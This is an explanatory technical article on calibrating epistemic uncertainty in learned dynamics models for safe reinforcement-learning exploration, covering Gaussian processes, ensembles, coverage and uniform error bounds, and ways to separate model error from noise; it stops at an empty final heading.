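# Calibrated epistemic uncertainty in learned dynamics models for safe exploration

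## What is a learned dynamics model, and why does safe exploration lean on its uncertainty?

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to recorded data, that predicts a system's next state from its current state and the action applied to it. For a cart on a track, the state is the cart's position and speed, and the action is the push from its motor. Such models are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by acting and recording the results. Safe exploration is the problem of doing this on a real machine while staying within safety limits, even during the agent's first clumsy attempts.

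The usual way to write the setting is

s′ = f(s, a) + w

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and w a random disturbance that averages zero. The function f is unknown. The agent collects transitions, each a record of s, a and s′, and fits a model of f to them.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. It takes a bad action, records the bad result and takes that action less often. If the bad result is a collision, the agent has already broken a safety limit by the time it learns, so it has to judge the action beforehand. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, explain why limits on position are harder to obey than limits on the controls. A drone's controller can always obey a cap on thrust because it chooses the thrust, but it cannot be sure of obeying a limit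 on position because it does not yet know where the drone will end up.

An agent can crash in a faithful simulator without doing damage, but many machines have no such simulator. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) notes that building one can be laborious or even impossible, for example when the task involves a lot of physical contact. Without one, the learned model has to serve as the simulator, and it is accurate only near the data it was trained on. An agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward also makes these errors more harmful, because it will tend to find actions whose reward the model overestimates. Frauenknecht and colleagues call this problem model exploitation. The model must therefore estimate its own error as well as make predictions.

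### Two kinds of uncertainty

Schiffer and Janson use the example of a drone that has to hover near a target without hitting anything. The day's weather pattern, which nobody knows in advance, affects how the drone responds to its controls. Air currents also jostle the drone at random from moment to moment. An hour of flight data can be enough to learn how the drone responds to its controls that day, but no amount of data makes the random gusts predictable.

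Uncertainty about the cart's response is epistemic because it concerns f, and more data could remove it. Uncertainty about the gust w is aleatoric and remains even when f is known exactly. Suppose the cart starts in the same state and gets the same push a hundred times. The scatter of the outcomes around their average is aleatoric. The gap between that average and the model's prediction is the model's error about f, which is the same in every trial.

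Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, warn that an agent unable to tell epistemic uncertainty from noise may keep choosing actions with noisy outcomes to learn from them, even when there is nothing left to learn. The safety margin for epistemic uncertainty can shrink as data come in, which lets the agent go further, but the margin for noise is permanent. Schiffer and Janson put the limits on the expected next position and move them inward by an amount that depends on the noise distribution. With Gaussian noise, some probability of a violation still remains, because a large enough disturbance is always possible.

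### Gaussian processes

Much of the theory of safe exploration uses Gaussian processes (GPs). A GP is a probability distribution over functions, fixed by two ingredients: a prior mean m, which is the best guess before any data, and a kernel k, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. With a common choice of kernel, nearby inputs have strongly correlated values and distant ones hardly any correlation. Write z for the pair (s, a). After some transitions, the prediction for one coordinate of the next state has mean and variance

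μ(z) = m(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ (y − m(Z))

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

Here Z is the list of recorded inputs, and y is the list of next-state values that followed them. The vector k(z) contains the covariance between the new input z and each recorded input, and the matrix K contains the covariances among the recorded inputs. λ² is the variance of the noise w, and I is the identity matrix.

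The mean is the prior guess m(z) plus a correction. The difference between the data and the prior guess is y − m(Z), and k(z) gives more weight to differences at inputs similar to z. The inverse matrix shrinks the correction to account for noise and keeps near-identical measurements from each counting as new evidence. The variance is its prior value k(z, z) minus the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about f at z.

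For example, suppose the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and there is a single recorded transition. Then σ is 0.10 at the recorded input and 0.80 one unit away. Three units away it is 1.00, the same as the prior value with no data.

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on Gaussian processes, point out that the variance σ² depends on the inputs and not on the observed outcomes. This both helps and hurts safety because, with the kernel and noise level fixed, σ falls wherever the agent has taken data, even if the outcomes there disagree badly with the predictions. σ² describes only uncertainty about f. Predicting the state a sensor will record requires adding the noise variance λ², so the GP keeps epistemic and aleatoric variance separate by construction.

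The drawback of exact Gaussian process regression is that its computation grows with the cube of the number of data points. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training examples for predicting a torque in a seven-jointed robot arm, so they used an approximation built on a subset of 4,096.

### Probabilistic ensembles

Neural networks handle large datasets and abrupt dynamics, such as a foot striking the ground, better. A probabilistic ensemble consists of several networks that each output a mean μᵢ and a noise variance vᵢ for the next state. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this method for neural networks in general in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, and Chua and colleagues built PETS, a reinforcement-learning method, on such a model.

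Training minimises, over the recorded transitions, the sum of

½ log vᵢ + (s′ − μᵢ)² / (2vᵢ)

The second term is large when the error is big compared with the predicted variance, and the first term grows with the variance, so the network is penalized if vᵢ is far too small or far too large for the data. But this only trains the network to estimate noise. Chua and colleagues stress that a single network's variance can take arbitrary values away from the training data.

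Hence the ensemble. Networks trained from different starting points, or on different resamplings of the data, should give similar answers where data are plentiful and different ones where they are scarce. Chua and colleagues resampled the data for each network and found five networks sufficient. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also recommended five, but resampling made their results worse, and they relied on random starting weights and random ordering of the data instead. For M networks, the three quantities of interest are

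mean: μ = (1/M) Σ μᵢ

disagreement: σ² = (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ)²

average noise variance: v = (1/M) Σ vᵢ

The total predictive variance is σ² + v, by the law of total variance. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017) uses this law to split a prediction's variance into an epistemic and an aleatoric part.

Suppose five networks predict that a push will bring the cart to 0.855, 0.885, 0.900, 0.915 and 0.945 m. Their mean is 0.900 m, and their disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, is 0.030 m. If each network also predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.002 m, the total standard deviation is still about 0.030 m, so nearly all of the uncertainty is about f.

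Which family works better depends on the problem. In the experiments of Chua and colleagues, a GP method slightly outperformed the ensemble on balancing a pole on a cart, but took too much computation to run on the three tasks with more dimensions. Frauenknecht and colleagues later described a small one-wheeled robot that learned to race with an ensemble model and beat a conventional predictive controller after 11 minutes of real-world interaction. The GP's σ follows from stated assumptions about f, whereas the ensemble's is a by-product of training and can be small even when all five networks make the same wrong prediction.

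### From an interval to a decision

Safe-exploration methods turn the mean and standard deviation into an interval, μ ± βσ, where the confidence multiplier β sets how many standard deviations of error to allow for. The agent may take an action only if every next state in the interval is safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) states the general rule that if a set of possible next states contains the true next state and every member is safe, then the true next state is safe.

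Checking only the next step is not enough, because a cart can be short of the wall and still moving too fast to stop. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore also require a planned route back to a region where a simple backup controller is known to be safe. For a car, the backup controller could hold it near the centre of its lane.

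Ignoring a model's uncertainty can lead to safety violations during learning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated two standard tasks: swinging up a pendulum under a limit on its angular velocity, and swinging up a pole on a cart under a limit on the cart's position. Their method required the safety constraint to hold under all 30 functions sampled from a GP, and it satisfied the constraint throughout learning. A version that checked only the GP's mean prediction violated the constraint in both tasks. On a remote-controlled race car, with ensembles in place of GPs, using only the mean prediction also led to worse collisions during training.

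Safe exploration requires some prior knowledge. Without it, any action might lead to any state, so nobody can certify even the first action as safe. The agent can't gather this knowledge first, because that would mean trying actions that may break the constraint. Koller and colleagues start from an approximate physics model and the backup controller. Vignola and colleagues assume a limit on how far the true dynamics can depart from a prior guess, and at least one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is safe for all dynamics within that limit.

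Suppose the cart is approaching a wall at 1.00 m. The model predicts that the next push will bring it to 0.90 m, with σ = 0.03 m, and the agent uses β = 2. The upper end of the interval is 0.90 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.96 m, short of the wall, so the agent may push. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.03 m, the wall is 3.33 standard deviations from the predicted position and the chance of a crash is about 0.04%, or one in 2,300.

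If the real errors are instead three times larger, with a standard deviation of 0.09 m, the agent's calculation doesn't change and it still pushes. But the wall is now only 1.11 standard deviations away, and the chance of a crash is about 13%. Tripling the standard deviation raises the risk roughly three-hundredfold because the tail of a Gaussian falls steeply. With the correct σ, the upper end would have been 1.08 m and the agent would not have pushed.

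Overstating σ also reduces performance. With β = 2, an agent using σ = 0.03 m accepts any push predicted to end short of 0.94 m, while one using σ = 0.09 m accepts only those predicted to end short of 0.82 m. If 0.03 m is correct, the second agent loses 12 cm of usable track and the data it could have collected there.

The 13% describes many different pushes for which the model gives the same margin and the same σ. Repeating one push from one state would give nearly the same result every time, crash or no crash, because this example has almost no noise. One push can therefore hardly show whether σ is calibrated, meaning that it matches the errors that actually occur.

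## What does it mean for the uncertainty to be calibrated?

Calibration requires σ to match the model's real errors, but researchers differ on which errors count, and over which states and actions. They use "calibrated" for two properties, and a model can have either one without the other. In forecasting and most of machine learning, the word refers to predictive calibration, which means that predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies, averaged over many cases. Safety proofs require a uniform error bound, which is a limit on the model's error that holds for every state and action throughout learning. Papers on safe exploration call a model that has such a bound "well-calibrated".

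### Predictive calibration

Take one coordinate of the next state, such as the cart's position. Let F be the model's cumulative distribution function for it, so that F(x) is the predicted probability of a value of x or less. The inverse F⁻¹(p) is then the p-quantile, the value with predicted probability p below it. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a dynamics model calibrated if

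P(S′ ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p for every p between 0 and 1

where S′ is the next state that follows a randomly drawn state and action, and F is the model's prediction for that pair.

If the model predicts 0.90 m for a push, with a standard deviation of 0.03 m, the 0.9-quantile is 0.938 m. Calibration means that, over many pushes, 90% end short of their own 0.9-quantiles, not that this particular push has a 90% chance of ending short of 0.938 m. Similarly, 95% of next states fall between their 0.025- and 0.975-quantiles, so the model's 95% intervals have 95% coverage.

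The probability P is taken over some distribution of cases, so a model is calibrated only relative to that distribution. A model calibrated for gentle pushes in the middle of the track may be badly calibrated for hard pushes near the wall. The condition also applies to the recorded next state, which includes noise, so it tests the epistemic and aleatoric variance together.

A calibrated model can still give wider intervals than necessary. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated forecasts. Each simulation drew a number m from a standard Gaussian, then drew the outcome from a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew m and predicted that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored m and always predicted the long-run distribution of outcomes, a Gaussian with mean 0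 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of the outcomes and were 3.29 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7% and were 4.65 units wide.

A climatological dynamics model would make the same prediction for every push, based on the spread of all next states in its data. It would satisfy the calibration condition for every p but still fail in particular cases. When m is 3, its 90% interval contains the outcome only about 25% of the time.

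Another forecaster in the simulation, borrowed from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's mean is always 0.5 too high, another's is always 0.5 too low, and the third has the right mean but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1, so every forecast is wrong. The 90% intervals contain the outcome about 86% of the time for each student with the wrong mean and about 97% of the time for the student with the wrong variance. The average coverage across the three is 89.5%, the same as Gneiting and colleagues measured.

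### Sharpness and scoring rules

Sharpness is how narrow the predictions are, and it can be computed without the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making predictions as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and conjectured that this would lead to the ideal forecast. A forecast is autocalibrated if, among all the cases that receive the same predicted distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. According to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), a version of the conjecture holds for autocalibrated forecasts, for which maximising sharpness is the same as minimising expected loss.

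The loss here is a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the predicted distribution is the true one. An example is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density the model assigned to the actual outcome. For a Gaussian prediction, it equals, up to a constant, the loss used to train the networks in a probabilistic ensemble. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the score averaged 1.41 for the ideal forecaster, 1.52 for Hamill's and 1.75 for the climatological one, so it distinguished forecasters with almost the same coverage.

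A proper score combines several kinds of failure in one number. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed how to separate them for outcomes with finitely many values. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a version that is easy to follow for a yes-or-no event, such as a crash. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let q be the predicted probability. Let c be the real frequency of the event among all cases with the same q, and r its true probability given everything in the model's input. Then the expected squared error is

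E[(q − y)²] = E[(q − c)²] + E[(c − r)²] + E[r(1 − r)]

The term with q − c measures miscalibration. The term with c − r measures the information lost when the model gives the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. The last term measures randomness that no model with the same input can remove.

In their example, the event has probability 0.9 in half of the cases and 0.1 in the other half, and the predictor always outputs 0.5. The event happens half the time, so miscalibration is zero. The information loss is 0.16 and the randomness is 0.09, for a total of 0.25. If the event were a crash, an agent could not use this perfectly calibrated model to tell a push that usually causes a crash from one that usually doesn't.

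Malik and colleagues argue that for reinforcement learning it is much better to be calibrated than sharp. They prove that when an outcome can take only finitely many values, a calibrated model gives the correct average for any function of that outcome. This is useful for estimating expected reward, where an overestimate in one case can offset an underestimate in another, but a safety limit has to hold in each case separately.

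### The uniform error bound

Safe exploration needs a statement about f itself. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, use a definition from Rothfuss and colleagues (2023), who call such a model "all-time calibrated". Write z for a state and action, n for the number of learning episodes so far, and j for a coordinate of the state. The definition requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

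|f_j(z) − μ_{n,j}(z)| ≤ β_n σ_{n,j}(z) for all z, all j and all n

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, for example 0.05, and the confidence multiplier β_n may grow from one episode to the next.

The words "for all" come inside the probability. With δ = 0.05, there is a 95% chance that the bound holds at every z throughout learning. A bound that held with probability 95% at each z separately would be much weaker, because it could fail at some z in almost every run. It would not protect an agent prone to model exploitation, because the agent's search for reward could lead it to exactly the z where the bound fails.

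Recent papers state the same requirement in terms of sets. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, take the set of all functions that stay within β_nσ_n of μ_n in every episode so far, and require f to be in it with probability at least 1 − δ. If f is in the set, a policy's real expected cost is no higher than its highest expected cost under any function in the set. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, extend the bound to the actions of an opponent, such as another driver who refuses to yield. Yang and colleagues, who study systems without noise, don't use probabilities, reasoning that strict safety has to cover even improbable next states. Their model maps each state and action to a set of possible next states, and is well-calibrated if that set always contains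 the true next state.

### Why neither property implies the other

Suppose an engineer tests a model on 1,000 transitions, 50 of which are near the wall. The model's 95% intervals contain the next state for all 950 other transitions but for none of the 50 near the wall. Coverage is 95%, but the intervals are useless for safety because they fail wherever a crash is possible. If the noise is small, the uniform error bound doesn't hold near the wall either.

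The uniform bound can also hold when the uncertainty is miscalibrated. If βσ is 10 m everywhere on a 2 m track, the bound certainly holds, but the interval has 100% coverage, so it is miscalibrated as a 95% interval. The bound also restricts only the product βσ, so a σ of 0.003 m with β = 20 gives the same 6 cm margin as a σ of 0.03 m with β = 2. If the errors are typically about 0.03 m, the model with σ = 0.003 m makes badly overconfident predictions, but it satisfies the bound whenever the other model does.

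The gap between the two properties widens with the number of steps. If each interval has 95% coverage and misses are independent, the chance that 100 intervals all contain the true value is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, five miss. For a 95% chance that all 100 are right, each needs about 99.95% coverage, which for Gaussian errors means widening the intervals from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard deviations. In practice, misses are seldom independent. A cart that keeps returning to the same part of the track encounters the same error in f each time, so it may go 100 steps without a miss or have dozens together. The uniform bound has to hold at infinitely many inputs, so it can't be derived by multiplying probabilities.

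The two properties are easy to confuse because they share a name. Sukhija and colleagues note that a GP satisfies their definition for a very rich class of functions. For neural networks, they suggest recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's uncertainty using separate data, and report that it works very well in practice. Wendl and colleagues and Ganguly and colleagues also suggest recalibration. But Sukhija and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues cite the method of Kuleshov and colleagues (2018), which Malik and colleagues use to obtain predictive calibration. This method corrects average frequencies and does not give a bound that holds at every z, so the central assumption of these safety proofs remains unproven for neural networks.

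### What is random?

In predictive calibration, the model is fixed and the test case is random. The meaning of the probability 1 − δ in a uniform error bound depends on whether f is fixed or random.

On the frequentist reading, f is fixed and the data are random. If one cart repeated its whole learning process many times, with different random gusts each time, then with δ = 0.05 the bound would hold throughout in at least 95% of the repetitions. This is true for any cart whose dynamics meet the stated assumptions. On the Bayesian reading, f is a random draw from a prior distribution. If a factory made 1,000 carts whose dynamics varied as the prior describes, the bound would hold for about 950 or more of them, but the failures may all be carts with an unusually sticky axle.

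The frequentist guarantee therefore holds for each cart individually, but it needs an explicit limit on how complicated f can be, and β depends on that limit. For this limit, Wendl and colleagues assume a known bound on the norm of f in the function space that the kernel defines. The Bayesian guarantee needs a prior that describes the real variety of carts. Sukhija and colleagues prove results for both settings.

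The data used to set the width of the intervals are another source of randomness. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, bounded this effect for conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from past errors. If the target miss rate is 5% and 1,000 past errors set the width, his bound implies that the true miss rate is at most 8.9%, with 95% probability over the draw of those errors.

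### Coverage on average, in groups and at a single state

After the failure near the wall, an engineer might ask whether 95% coverage can be required there too, or even at every state. Statisticians distinguish three levels of coverage. Marginal coverage is an average over all cases. Group-wise coverage must hold within each of several groups chosen in advance. Conditional coverage must hold at each individual input.

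*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Her 95% intervals could contain the true value for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25, as long as they contain it for more than 95% of the other patients.

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage whatever the shape of the distribution, provided only that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. In its simplest form, it ranks n past errors of a fixed model from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, it uses the error at rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, as the half-width of every new interval.

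With 1,000 past errors, that rank is 951. If the 50 largest errors are the 50 near the wall, the half-width is the smallest of those 50. A new transition near the wall then has only about a 2% chance of being covered, although overall coverage is the guaranteed 95%.

Requiring coverage within each group fixes this if the engineer knows which group to specify. When the rule uses only the 50 errors near the wall, it picks the 49th smallest, and coverage there rises to about 96%. Vovk proved that this works for groups defined in advance, again assuming only exchangeability. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) divides the whole input space into small cells and requires coverage in each. This is possible because each cell has a positive probability and so accumulates data.

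A single state in a continuous space has zero probability, and the method breaks down. Both papers prove that intervals guaranteed to have conditional coverage for every possible distribution must be infinitely long, except at inputs that recur exactly. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Pick a state on the track and imagine a second track that is identical, except that within a tiny distance of that state the cart ends up somewhere completely different.
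2. If the odd patch is small enough, 1,000 transitions will almost certainly include none from it, so the data look the same on both tracks and the method produces the same interval.
3. The guarantee has to hold on the second track as well, so the interval must include that other place.
4. The other place could be anywhere, so the interval has to extend without limit.

Relaxing the demand a little does not help much. Barber and colleagues required 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of cases, without naming the subgroups in advance. Using 99.5% intervals for every case achieves this, because even if all the misses fall in one such subgroup, its miss rate is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. Subgroups as small as the 5% of transitions near the wall would require 99.75% intervals. Informative intervals become possible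 again if the engineer restricts the subgroups to a simple family, such as all balls around a point, and has enough data for the family's complexity. Researchers are still looking for useful compromises, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes several that partly get around the impossibility result, including one that requires correct average coverage after weighting the cases by a function of the input.

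These theorems concern the next state s′, but safe exploration needs bounds on its mean, f. Lei and Wasserman point out that useful confidence bands for the mean do not exist either without assumptions about the distribution. Medarametla and Candès similarly concluded in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) that estimating the median in this setting is as hard as predicting the next outcome.

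A uniform error bound must therefore rest on assumptions about f, usually some form of smoothness, that rule out small regions where f behaves unexpectedly. No amount of test data can replace these assumptions. Yang and colleagues prove that exploration also depends on them. An agent can expand the region it knows to be safe only if data from inside that region are informative about what lies outside, which requires some continuity in the dynamics.

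### Why too narrow is worse than too wide

Predictive calibration requires predicted and observed frequencies to be equal, so a model can violate it by being either overconfident or underconfident. Malik and colleagues measure the violation by summing the squared differences between the two frequencies. This measure penalizes an interval meant to have 95% coverage equally whether its real coverage is 90% or 100%. The logarithmic score distinguishes the two directions. For Gaussian errors, a standard deviation three times too small adds 2.90 to the expected score, while one three times too large adds 0.65.

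The difference between widening and narrowing the interval is even greater for safety, because widening it can only remove actions from the agent's permitted list, while narrowing it can add actions that lead to a crash. This is why the uniform error bound is an inequality, which allows the error to be smaller than βσ but never larger.

The agent can recover from a margin that is too wide if new data shrink it, but it cannot recover from a crash. However, if the margin is so wide that the agent can never leave its starting region, it never collects those data. Yang and colleagues call an overly small safe region practically meaningless because the agent cannot complete any task inside it.

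## Can ignorance be checked separately from noise?

A test compares a model's predictions with recorded next states, but the uniform error bound concerns f, which no sensor records. The gap between a recorded next state and the prediction μ is

s′ − μ = (f − μ) + w

and the data show only the sum. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that nobody observes the true distribution of outcomes directly. Coverage tests can therefore check only total calibration, which means that σ² + v matches the spread of s′ − μ. Safety also needs epistemic calibration, which means that σ matches the size of f − μ.

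### How noise hides a wrong σ

Suppose gusts scatter the cart's next position with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the model knows this. Its errors about f have a standard deviation of 0.03 m, but it claims 0.01 m. With β = 2, the agent allows 2 cm for errors about f when it should allow 6 cm. An engineer now tests the model's 95% intervals on new transitions. If noise and errors are both Gaussian, the calculation is

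claimed total: √(0.10² + 0.01²) = 0.1005 m

real total: √(0.10² + 0.03²) = 0.1044 m

half-width of the claimed interval: 1.96 × 0.1005 = 0.1970 m

real coverage: P(|Z| < 0.1970 / 0.1044) = P(|Z| < 1.887) = 94.1%

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The model's σ is three times too small, yet coverage falls by less than one percentage point. To tell a miss rate of 5.92% from one of 5%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the engineer needs

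n = [1.96 √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 √(0.0592 × 0.9408)]² / (0.0592 − 0.05)² ≈ 4,600

independent transitions. If the engineer could see f itself, the claimed 95% interval for it would contain it only 49% of the time, and five independent checks would give the same power.

Extra data don't help if the noise estimate is also wrong. If the model estimates a noise standard deviation of 0.104 m, only 4% too high, its total uncertainty is almost exactly right and coverage is 95%. In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) warn that two wrong estimates can add up to roughly the right total.

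They also point out that errors about f at different inputs are not independent. Suppose the data follow y = ax plus noise, and a perfectly calibrated method computes a 95% interval for the slope a. If the interval contains the true slope, the resulting band contains the true line at every x. Otherwise, it misses the line everywhere except at the origin. The band's coverage on any one dataset is therefore either 100% or 0%, despite the method's perfect calibration. Similarly, a whole learning run is only one trial of a uniform error bound, however many transitions it contains.

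### Repeating the same push

The most direct check is to return the cart to the same state and repeat the same push. The average of 100 next states differs from f by only about 0.10/√100 = 0.01 m, so an error of 0.03 m stands out. Repeating the push 100 times at each of six inputs, 600 pushes in all, would detect the false σ with 80% power if the errors at the six inputs are independent. But the engineer would learn the model's error at only those six inputs. Repeats also require accurate resets, which are easy for a cart but hard for a drone in flight, and the engineer can't safely repeat a push that might send the cart into the wall.

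Two repeats per input are enough if there are many inputs. Multiplying the two residuals gives

E[(s′₁ − μ)(s′₂ − μ)] = (f − μ)²

because the two noise terms are independent and average zero. A single product is mostly noise, but the average over many inputs estimates the mean squared error about f, which the engineer can compare with the average σ². For the cart this takes about 1,300 pairs, or 2,600 pushes. Unlike the coverage test, it doesn't rely on the model's noise estimate, so it also works when that estimate is 4% too high.

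The second push can start from a slightly different state, as long as the model's error is nearly the same at both states. But the noise in the two pushes must be independent. If one long gust affects both pushes, its effect on the product will look like error in the model of f.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use this product to correct a model's claimed variance for yes-or-no outcomes. They divide each product by the claimed variance, average the results over a separate set of pairs, and scale the claimed variance by an upper confidence limit on that average. The true probability for a randomly drawn case then lies within 4.5 corrected standard deviations of the prediction at least 95% of the time. This bound requires no assumption about how the true probability depends on the input. They explain that a known impossibility result for estimating probabilities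 doesn't apply because it concerns data with one outcome per input.

The product formula also holds for continuous next states, but the confidence limit assumes bounded outcomes, so it does not cover Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs, which makes it weaker than a uniform bound.

### Predicting pairs of outcomes

A model can also learn its own epistemic uncertainty from pairs of independent labels for the same input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model outputs 50% for a large group of scans. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. If each scan has only one doctor's verdict,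 the data look the same in both cases. A second independent verdict separates them, because the two doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but never on the clear ones.

Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict both verdicts, letting it see the first before it predicts the second. If it already knows the true probability, seeing the first verdict doesn't help. For an outcome y, the epistemic variance is

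p(y) × [p(y again, after seeing y) − p(y)]

For the clear scans, the probability of a second "cast" verdict rises from 0.5 to 1 after the first, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as for a probability equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the ambiguous scans, the probability stays at 0.5, so the variance is zero. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model with calibrated predictions of pairs is also "second-order calibrated". This means that, among inputs the model doesn't distinguish, its prediction equals the average true probability and its epistemic variance equals the variance of the true probabilities.

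They tested this on images that more than 50 people had each labelled. Their better model estimated an epistemic variance of 0.054 when its actual squared error was 0.052, while an ordinary ensemble estimated 0.014 when its error was 0.053. They also tried a navigation task where an agent can take a shortcut across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The model learned from pairs of routes by experts who always knew where the patch was, but its input showed the patch only half the time. When the patch wasn't shown, a limit on the model's epistemic uncertainty ruled out the routes across the lake and left only those around it.

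Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to k outcomes per input, which they call higher-order calibration. The model must predict the whole distribution of true probabilities within a group of inputs, and a larger k reveals more of that distribution. Two outcomes are enough when the measure of uncertainty is variance-like, as σ² is. The amount of data needed grows roughly as the number of possible outcomes to the power k, so the method doesn't transfer directly to a continuous next state, which has infinitely many possible values. An engineer could divide the track into bins, or use only the mean and variance and return to the product of residuals.

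### Scoring joint predictions

Neighbouring inputs, like repeats, give information about σ, because an error about f at one input also affects those near it. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) argued in *From Predictions to Decisions* for judging a model on its joint prediction of several outcomes rather than on its prediction of each one separately.

Suppose one model of the cart has a noise standard deviation of 0.10 m and σ = 0.03 m, and another has 0.104 m and 0.01 m. Their predictions for a single push are almost identical. But for the average of 100 pushes from the same state, the first predicts a spread of 0.032 m around μ and the second 0.014 m, because noise averages out and an error about f does not. A joint score, such as the logarithmic score for all 100 outcomes together, can therefore distinguish the two models.

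This idea carries over to continuous dynamics with little change. A GP gives the covariance between its errors at any two inputs, and for an ensemble, the engineer can compute the covariance from the networks' predictions at those inputs. The test needs clusters of nearby transitions that the model didn't train on, and it depends on the model's assumption about how quickly errors change between inputs. A joint score also only ranks models, so even the best-scoring one may have poor uncertainty estimates. Sluijterman and colleagues warn that a model can get a better logarithmic score by predicting the mean more accurately, even if its uncertainty estimate has become worse.

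### Simulators in which f is known

In a simulator, the engineer knows f and can check σ directly. Sluijterman and colleagues propose generating many datasets from the same f and measuring how often the model's interval for f contains the true value at each input. They used 100 simulated datasets from a simple curve to compare a bootstrap, which trains networks on resampled data, with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its outputs vary.

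Both methods' intervals for outcomes had close to the intended 80% and 90% coverage in every simulation. But their 80% intervals for f contained the true value in every simulation at some inputs and hardly ever at others. In another experiment, where data were scarce in the middle of the range, dropout's 80% intervals for outcomes covered 83.1% and the bootstrap's 86.8%, so dropout looked better. Yet dropout's intervals for f were narrower where data were scarce than where they were plentiful, so an agent relying on them would have been most confident in the region with the least data.

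For a more realistic test, Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a model to real housing data and treated that model as the truth. An engineer could do the same with a robot's recorded transitions. The result would apply to the fitted system, which may lack the abrupt contacts that make the real system dangerous.

### Newer tests of epistemic uncertainty

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 address epistemic uncertainty by name, but they differ in what they can detect. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test for yes-or-no outcomes that needs only one outcome per input. It groups cases in which the ensemble members make similar predictions, and compares two numbers within each group. One is the average squared gap between the members' predictions and the observed frequency, and the other is the members' variance. If c is the observed frequency, m the members' average prediction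 and V their variance, the average squared gap is

(c − m)² + V

It equals V whenever c = m, whatever the size of V, so an ensemble can pass the test whether its members disagree by 0.001 or by 0.3. The test is stricter than ordinary calibration because it requires the mean to be right within finer groups, but it can't detect when σ is too small.

Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, predict a set of probability distributions for each input and measure how often the set contains the true one. This is close to what a safety proof requires of a set of possible dynamics. However, measuring this is possible only where the true distribution is known or can be estimated from many repeated outcomes.

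For continuous outcomes, *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the noise estimate by one factor and the epistemic estimate by another, and fits both factors to single outcomes. Its intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two methods that each calibrated only one of the estimates. Single outcomes can help to separate noise from ignorance because the two may vary differently across inputs. For example, if the gusts are equally strong everywhere on the track, the engineer can measure them where data are plentiful and attribute any extra spread elsewhere to errors about f. But this fails if the gusts are stronger near the wall. Azizi and colleagues accordingly say that the ratio of the two factors can be interpreted only when both estimates are already reliable up to scale.

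### When no model in the class is right

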